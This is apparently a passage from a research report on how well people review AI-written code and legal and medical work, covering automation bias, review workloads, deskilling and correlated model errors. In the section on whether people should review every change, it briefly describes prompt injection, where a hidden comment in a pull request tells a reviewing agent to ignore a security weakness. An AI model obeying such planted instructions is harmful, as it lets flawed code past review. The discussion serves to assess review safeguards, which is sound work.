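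The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the count did not rise because changes were getting smaller.

The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

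The percentages partly obscure how much reviewing people did, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People commented on more of them, about 65 compared with about 39, but the number with no recorded human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The usual signs that many more faults were getting through did not appear. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

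This is good evidence against the claim that quality collapses as soon as people review less, but weaker evidence that quality held up. He and colleagues warn that merge and revert rates miss unnoticed defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady merge rate is also a weaker sign of quality if reviewers have become more willing to approve code. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier number, but pull requests rose faster.

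The flat figures have at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. People may never have caught many serious faults, as the older research at Microsoft suggests. Or the damage may take longer than ten months to show. The company's records are not enough to tell which explanation applies, and a firm that wants to cut human review should know which one applies to it.

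Some of the time saved in writing code was also lost to slower review. The researchers found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human review, not by getting people to review faster.

### When a comment is an instruction

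Counting the changes people commented on can overstate how much independent review took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 AI-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones in the same public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so by this measure AI authorship appeared to make no difference.

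Among pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones but only 8% of the AI-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

Someone who gives an agent instructions acts more like a supervisor than a peer reviewer. After several rounds, she has helped shape the code she is meant to judge. That may produce better code, but it leaves the team without a reviewer who had no part in writing it. A manager who counts her comments as peer review will wrongly think the code has been independently checked.

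Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, which is a major limitation because someone can read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything. In a wider group of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, but some of those may have had a careful reader. On the other hand, the researchers' category for ordinary human review includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

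### AI tools that review code

An AI review tool comments on a pull request and may propose a correction. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% had personally used AI for review. Of those who answered questions about how they used it, 79% asked it to help them understand a change, and 46% had it draft comments and then chose which to post. About 23% let it post unedited comments automatically.

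Among respondents, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% thought it had made them worse, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Those who had used it personally reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

These results are compatible, because a tool can save ten minutes on each review and the reviewer can still fall behind if twice as many pull requests arrive. The survey suggests that a company can't fix its review queue just by buying a tool, but it doesn't show that AI review is useless.

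Reviewers also complained about the tools. Fifty-four percent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said that the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% often worried that their own review was inadequate.

Qodo, which sells an AI review tool, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was switched on. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents could review code without people. In its sample of public projects, authors or maintainers merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed (127 of 281), compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176).

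They then looked at the 98 pull requests that only agents had reviewed and that were closed without merging. Using keywords and manual checks, they separated the agents' comments that raised something important, such as a crash or a security weakness, from noise. In 60% of these pull requests, at most about 30% of the comments raised anything important. The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute to people abandoning changes.

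The evidence does not support that conclusion well. The study did not measure the noise in comments on merged changes, so comments on abandoned changes may have been no noisier. In its data, agents working alone commented on changes but never formally approved or rejected them. A pull request with only AI comments may therefore be one that no maintainer cared about and that would have failed however good the comments were.

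Their study and Duma's also draw on the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, which researchers first described in 2025. Newer agents may review better. Even so, the 45% figure is a reason not to treat Qodo's 80% as proof that people are no longer needed. A pull request can lack human comments because the tool reviewed it well or because nobody was interested in it.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

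In early March 2026, some customers could not see prices or check out on Amazon's shopping site and app. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", and the Financial Times then reported that AI was part of a wider problem.

*'Proceed with caution'*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), covers a Financial Times report about Amazon and the company's reply. Citing internal documents and emails, the Financial Times reported that Amazon held a mandatory meeting about several outages. One document described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

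Amazon told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said it did not require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Some of this disagreement may be a difference in wording. An incident could be related to AI without involving AI-written code if, for example, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. Managers may also have discussed a sign-off rule without adopting it. But the two accounts conflict on whether the rule existed, and Rogelberg does not resolve this. The episode is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code took down Amazon's shop, or that Amazon responded by requiring senior approval.

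The reported rule would make code review hierarchical, like supervision in a law firm. A senior engineer is more likely to know which other systems a change could break, so her approval might have prevented a fault like the one in the email product. But the rule would add work for people who are already hard to replace as reviewers. It would also leave senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes without the extra check, and the person who added the false citations in *Johnson v Dunn* was a partner.

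### Whether people should review every change

Some companies have already stopped reviewing code by hand. Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI and StrongDM, a software company, have built systems in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code. By contrast, OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, require human review of every pull request in their guidelines, citing security and the need for a person to be responsible.

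Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, makes the fullest case for ending compulsory human review. He argues that AI agents can now achieve every goal of code review at lower cost. They can check a change against the whole program and its history, while a person usually reads only the diff. They can also enforce a team's style and explain the code to colleagues.

Monperrus also thinks it is a mistake to have AI write code and people approve it. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error, and a tired reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. As output grows, the reviewer has less time for each change, so review delays the work and gives little protection. He would have a second, independent agent review the code and call in a person only when it was uncertain or the change was risky enough. He would keep human approval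 for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

His argument about tired reviewers fits the data from the company that He et al. studied. The median reviewer there still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but it is hard to believe that they read all the extra pull requests carefully.

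The claim that agents can already do the job is less convincing. Monperrus presents no new experiment. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known problems in open-source programs, which is a different task from noticing problems nobody has described. He also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people. But he argues elsewhere that people rarely find deep errors, so an agent that only matches them would not find many either.

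Agents may also be poor substitutes when the aim of review is to spread knowledge. A developer who reads an AI's summary of a change may not learn as much as one who has to decide whether to accept it. One of Newman's interviewees was reluctant to let his review agent work alone because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Survey respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

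Security is a more specific reason to keep people involved. An attacker can hide an instruction in a pull request, perhaps in a comment, that tells the reviewing agent to ignore a weakness. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this, and that human reviewers are not vulnerable in the same way. He also accepts that an agent may miss the kind of weakness it tends to introduce. He suggests using several different agents and specialised security models. This should help with blind spots, but a hidden instruction could still work on all of them.

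Responsibility is harder to replace, because if an agent approves a change that exposes customers' private data, no named person has decided that the change was safe. Monperrus replies that teams should deal with ethical questions when they decide what to build and when they monitor the finished product. That would catch a plan to collect too much data, but it might not catch a coding mistake with the same effect.

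Requiring a person to review every change also has a problem, because a rule cannot make anyone read the code they approve. A company could comply by having developers click a button 300 times a week, much as the three lawyers fined in Kansas signed briefs without checking them.

Most projects with an AI policy allow AI-assisted contributions under certain conditions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI.

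Monperrus and his opponents would both have a person check a change to a payment system, so they mainly disagree about routine work. His approach depends on a person or an agent correctly deciding which changes are routine before a person has read them. Under his approach, the faulty change to the email product would probably have looked like an ordinary bug fix and skipped human review, although whatever review it received also missed the fault.

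## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors, and how they keep the skill

Supervision, sign-off and peer review all assume that a competent reviewer will notice the errors in a piece of work. The false citations in court hardly test this assumption, because nobody responsible looked them up. Code review records show who approved a change, but seldom what the approver missed. To test the assumption properly, researchers must know in advance where the errors are, and most such experiments with generative AI have used doctors.

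### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If a junior lawyer has AI mark the risky clauses in a contract, she makes an error of commission when she strikes out a harmless clause because the AI marked it, and an error of omission when she overlooks a risky clause because the AI left it unmarked.

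*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of over-reliance on machines to studies of aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained over-reliance as a problem of how people allocate attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to a machine that seems dependable. A partner does the same with a dependable associate, usually for good reason. Giving a machine less attention becomes a bias when the machine is less dependable than it seems.

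### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the design and planned analysis of a randomised trial about three weeks before it began. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

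In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The graders did not know which group each doctor was in. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

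The trial is good evidence that training and being free to choose whether to use AI do not protect people from its mistakes. It had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no group given the same wrong advice by a human colleague. Doctors might have believed a colleague just as readily, in which case the trial measured trust in advice generally rather than trust in AI specifically.

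Experienced reviewers seem to catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, and the study involved no generative AI. But the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a good first month with a new tool, after which even a firm's senior staff may stop checking closely.

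The task in one dermatology study is closer to legal work because the AI cited sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI answer with citations. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

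In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the wrong answers that appeared well supported may also have come from harder questions. Still, the result should worry a partner who plans to check an AI-drafted brief by glancing at the cited passages, because a passage that seems to support a bad argument may persuade her more than no citation would.

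More warnings are unlikely to help people who have already had 20 hours of them, but telling reviewers where to look might. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that they scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Part of the gain may depend on the kind of error, because other models can probably recognise a planted mistake more easily than one they would have made themselves.

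### What programmers and lawyers miss

Code review offers a clearer test of errors of omission. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers planted faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review three programs each: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that identified every planted fault. They compared the 72 resulting reviews. The developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults both with GPT-4's review and without help. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% of the faults on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%.

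When developers started from GPT-4's review, they concentrated on the lines it had commented on. These reviews covered 371 different lines in all, while the reviews developers wrote alone covered 484. Developers were also given a complete review that the researchers had written. They thought AI had written it too, and they usually kept all its findings. The finished review was therefore about as complete as the one the developer started from.

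AI review tools newer than GPT-4 still miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known defects from open-source projects, and the best found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful. A developer who sees mostly useful comments may well conclude that the tool is thorough.

Labelling code as AI-written may make reviewers spend longer on it without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was complex. Their eyes moved across it in much the same way as across unlabelled code,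 which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found. An earlier study linked longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

The evidence on lawyers is much thinner. Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, examined that state's rules and guidance on AI in *From Process to Evidence*. He argues that a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. He says existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how often reviewers notice. Any catch rate given for lawyers reviewing AI drafts is therefore a guess or a figure borrowed from medicine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that formal studies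 of how developers oversee AI agents are also still lacking.

A partner who has practised housing law for twenty years will notice that a brief on homelessness ignores the leading case, without redoing the research. Williams therefore goes a little too far in also arguing that a reviewer can find a controlling case the AI left out only by redoing the research. But the partner can notice the omission only in a field she knows well, and she acquired that knowledge by doing research herself.

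### When people do better with AI

Chanda's physicians did better overall with AI, even though it led some of them to abandon correct answers. Results from other trials are mixed. In a randomised trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than doctors with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises that trial and two later ones. In one of the later trials, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the other (Everett and colleagues, 2026), doctors who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether they consulted it for a first or a second opinion. None of the three trials showed that a doctor with AI reliably does better than AI alone.

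That last result casts some doubt on human review. A reviewer who adds her own judgement to a good AI's output should usually make the pair more accurate than the AI alone. When the pair does no better, she may be overruling correct answers about as often as she corrects wrong ones. But these trials tested diagnosis from information the researchers supplied. They did not test whether a lawyer can spot that a draft contradicts something her client told her by telephone, which was not in the information given to the AI.

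The good and bad results differ most in how often the AI was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and incorrect advice made accuracy worse than it was with no advice. A model that is rarely wrong has few chances to mislead its users. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used a model that reads tissue images and does not generate text. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

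The same review of medical education reports that people also defer more to advice that is harder to check independently. This fits the legal cases, where finding a citation is much quicker than judging whether the case supports the argument. Chanda's physicians also formed their own answer before seeing the AI's, unlike a partner who reads a finished draft. Everett's trial suggests that the order makes little difference to average accuracy, but the order may matter more for catching the AI's mistakes, because a person without her own answer has nothing to compare the AI's with.

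Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which an AI chatbot prepared information before the patient saw a specialist. Researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the AI's help, and did little better than chance. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the AI's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

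### How better drafts can let more errors through

Suppose a law firm sends out 100 documents a week. 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of these, so one flawed document goes out each week. The firm then adopts AI and produces 300 documents a week with the same reviewers, who now have ten minutes for each document instead of half an hour. Only 3% of the drafts now contain a serious error, but suppose the reviewers catch just half of them. Of the nine flawed drafts each week, an average of 4.5 go out uncorrected.

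The number of errors that escape review is the number of documents, times the share that contain an error, times the share of errors that review misses. In this example, AI lowered the share of documents with an error, but the firm's response to AI raised both the number of documents and the share of errors missed. All the figures are hypothetical, and the drop in the catch rate from 80% to 50% most needs evidence. Fatigue makes some drop plausible. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% of developers said they had less patience and focus for review than before AI, and 19% disagreed.

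| What the firm does | Documents | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Triples output, same reviewers | 300 | 3% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Triples output and review time | 300 | 3% | 80% | 1.8 |
| Uses AI but keeps output the same | 100 | 3% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Triples output with far better AI | 300 | 0.6% | 50% | 0.9 |

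To get back to one escaped error a week while sending out 300 documents, reviewers would have to catch 89% of the errors, a higher share than they caught when they had three times as long. If they kept catching half, the share of drafts with an error would have to fall below 0.7%. Cutting output would also be unattractive. With 3% of drafts flawed and half the errors caught, the firm could send out only about 67 documents a week to keep the expected number of escaped errors at one, fewer documents than it sent before it had AI.

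A client may care more about the risk of an error in her own document than about the firm's weekly total of escaped errors. That risk rises from 1% to 1.5% when the firm triples its output with the same reviewers. If the firm also triples its review time, the risk falls to 0.6%, but the weekly total still rises from 1.0 to 1.8. A regulator who counts complaints would see a worse result even though each client would be safer. The extra 200 documents may also help people who would otherwise have had no lawyer and whose own attempts might have contained far more errors.

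Software could reverse the result if it caught errors before the reviewers saw the drafts. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors the researchers had inserted into excerpts from legal briefs. If a checker caught 84% of all nine flawed drafts, about 1.4 would reach the reviewers, who would catch half and miss about 0.7. But the checker looks only for citation errors. If those account for three of the nine flawed drafts, it would catch about 2.5, and the reviewers would still miss more than three of the remaining 6.5.

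The checker also raises false alarms. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 55%. This implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. Reviewers would have to spend time investigating the false ones or learn to ignore them, which would defeat the checker's purpose. If reviewers assumed that the checker had dealt with the citations, they might also look at them less carefully themselves, as the developers did with the lines that GPT-4 had not commented on.

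### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that produce scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

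He starts from the fact that policies often permit a risky algorithm provided a person oversees it. This describes many government systems, but it fits professional review less well. The partner's duty to check a brief existed before AI, so regulators did not create it to make AI acceptable. The comparison fits better when an organisation cites human review as its reason for adopting a system it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

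Green then argues that people cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The medical trials partly support him, since trained doctors did follow planted errors. But "cannot" is too strong as a general claim. Chanda's physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers that appeared to have no support, and a traffic light improved the scores of Qazi's physicians. A lawyer can look up a case, but a judge has nothing to check a risk score against on the day, because it predicts something that has not happened yet.

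He then argues that a requirement for oversight makes the system look safe anyway. The requirement reassures the public and lets the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong. This claim is about how institutions behave, so experiments on reviewers cannot settle it. Williams gives it some support with his finding that New York legal bodies without evidence about AI's reliability prescribed training, checklists and review instead. A State Bar committee questioned whether lawyers can supervise a system they don't understand, then told them to vet it for reliability and accuracy. On the other hand, courts regularly ask who could have prevented the error, and lawyers who learn they will be blamed for a tool's mistakes may decide not to use it.

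Green concludes that requiring oversight can legitimise systems that governments should not be using, without fixing their faults. Whether the requirement does harm depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would drop the algorithm, Green is right that the requirement does harm by keeping it in use. If the agency would run the algorithm without oversight, an overseer who catches half the errors is much better than none. A flawed system with a flawed overseer may still do better than the people it replaced, who also made mistakes.

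Most of these objections don't undermine his remedy. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the justification. A private law firm doesn't need public approval to buy drafting software, but it is fair to ask the firm for evidence that its reviewers catch errors, which few firms seem to have. A firm could easily produce this evidence for citations. For an AI summary of ten thousand documents, it might find that no affordable amount of review works and that it should not rely on the summary.

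### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Today's good reviewers learned to review by doing the work themselves. A law firm partner recognises when a draft cites a case for more than it supports because she once made that mistake and a senior lawyer sent her draft back. AI could weaken experienced people's skills or stop beginners from developing them.

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced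 it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A fall of six percentage points is large for people with that much experience. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and something else may have changed when the AI arrived, such as the doctors' workload or which patients were examined without AI. The study also did not establish whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without AI. They may have lost the skill, or got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and stopped searching as actively.

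The AI in these clinics detected shapes in images and did not generate anything, but the doctors' task is closer to review than the tasks in most studies of skill. Like a reviewer checking dozens of citations, the doctor is looking for something rare and easy to miss. Nobody has yet done the equivalent study on lawyers, which would plant errors in their drafts and count how many they catch, with and without AI, before and after their firm adopts it.

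*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

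The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. Reviewers do similar work, so these programmers had missed practice in the skill they would most need to check an AI's code later. Those who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones may simply have asked more questions. Anthropic, which ran the research, sells an AI coding assistant and had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

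The experiment measured what people had learned shortly after a single session, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up or fallen further behind over the following months. It also compared people on the same tasks, while in practice a junior with AI might attempt more work, and more varied work, than one without it. Still, it is fairly good evidence that beginners learn less from a task when they complete it with AI.

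Juniors also learn from seniors' comments on their work, and many programmers think AI has weakened this. Among the 322 developers who answered the question in Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that their review interactions with authors felt less like mentoring opportunities than before AI, and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee said he was no longer building up engineers through his reviews and was "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

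These reports describe how review feels, mostly to the people giving the advice, and don't show that junior developers learned less. Some juniors may learn more from an AI assistant, which can explain code patiently at any hour, than from a tired colleague's comments. But if a junior doesn't read a senior's comment and just passes it to an agent that fixes the code, she learns nothing from the time the senior spent on it.

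### Whether professions will run short of supervisors

Many people go further and predict that in ten or fifteen years professions will have too few people competent to check AI's work, because AI will do the work that juniors used to do and firms will hire fewer juniors or teach them less. The studies above are relevant to this prediction but do not establish it.

A shortage would also require three other conditions. Firms would have to knowingly let training decline, which is possible because a firm that trains a junior well may lose her to a competitor that didn't pay for the training. There would have to be no good substitute for the training that the old junior work provided. And demand for supervisors would have to hold up, although AI may become reliable enough in some areas that firms need fewer of them.

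Nobody can test the forecast directly yet, because the first lawyers to train with generative AI are only now starting to supervise. It came into common use only after late 2022, so a lawyer who started training with it in 2023 has about three years' experience. In the SRA's illustration of supervision, a solicitor at that stage oversees a colleague. Researchers could test whether these lawyers find planted errors as well as those who trained earlier do, but would have to allow for the difference in experience.

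A firm can act on the smaller findings without believing the forecast. In the opening example, the partner could ask her associate to read all forty cases and summarize each decision in a sentence before opening the AI's draft. This would take up some of the time the AI saved, but the associate would have her own view before she read the draft, and she would learn the cases as the partner once did.

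## Failures that review of human work was not built to find

A skilled, attentive reviewer can still miss an error if her method assumes something untrue about the worker. A partner who reads three of the forty cases cited in a brief assumes that any mistakes are particular to that associate, that the associate's earlier work indicates how reliable this brief is, and that the associate could explain why each case is cited. She also assumes that the associate did the work personally and that nothing leaves the office before someone senior has read it. These assumptions are all less safe with AI, although human workers sometimes violate them too.

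### Mistakes that models share

The SRA's fictional conveyancing firm shows how a shared error can get past supervision without any AI. The firm wrote a detailed template for advising clients on leases from one housing developer, and the developer later changed its standard terms. Six paralegals kept using the old template because they did not realise they also had to read the leases, so clients got wrong advice about the fees they would owe. The partner in charge reviewed current work only when a paralegal asked her a tricky question, and she did not investigate when the first clients complained. Over five years passed before anyone noticed the error, and a tribunal fined the firm £15,000.

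Sampling works differently on an error like this. A partner who reads one letter in twenty will find at most about one in twenty of the separate mistakes that six paralegals make, but if every letter contains the same mistake, she can find it by checking one letter against the lease. Comparing the letters with each other or with the template won't reveal it, however many she compares, because they all agree.

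A firm that drafts everything with one language model is in a similar position. It might ask a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same ones. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more wrong answers in common, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, weaker models scored too high, because the marking model had made some of the same mistakes.

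Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The pairs came from RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets for which people had already recorded the right choice. The open-weight models in the table are smaller ones that anyone can download and run.

| Judges | Average accuracy, RewardBench | Average accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Equivalent number of independent judges, RewardBench |
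|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 65% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 71% | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 67% | 3.8 |

The last column comes from the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when knowing one judge's errors doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same pairs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three gave as much independent information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

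Adding weaker models brought in more independent information but did not always make the verdict more accurate. On RewardBench, a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone.

The company that made a model is also a poor guide to how much its errors will differ from another model's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of texts together, which detects shared patterns whatever the texts mean. It then measured how much the models' failures overlapped on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar. A firm could use such a measure to choose a model to check another's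 work, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to professional review, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and technical tutorials. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than four errors in ten. That pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and some of its records are incomplete.

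People share errors too. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that encloses them.

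Ron and colleagues also tried running three programs at once and taking the majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong support for the method. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting helped much less with mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Adding a second or third AI reviewer probably also gives good protection against mistakes peculiar to one model but little against mistakes that models share.

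*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared models with people on questions about what one can infer from short texts. Nine models gave as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while ten human answers gave as much as 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison probably favors people. Kohli drew the human answers at random from the pooled responses of 100 people, so the estimate cannot show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli also treated the answer that most of those 100 people chose as the correct one.

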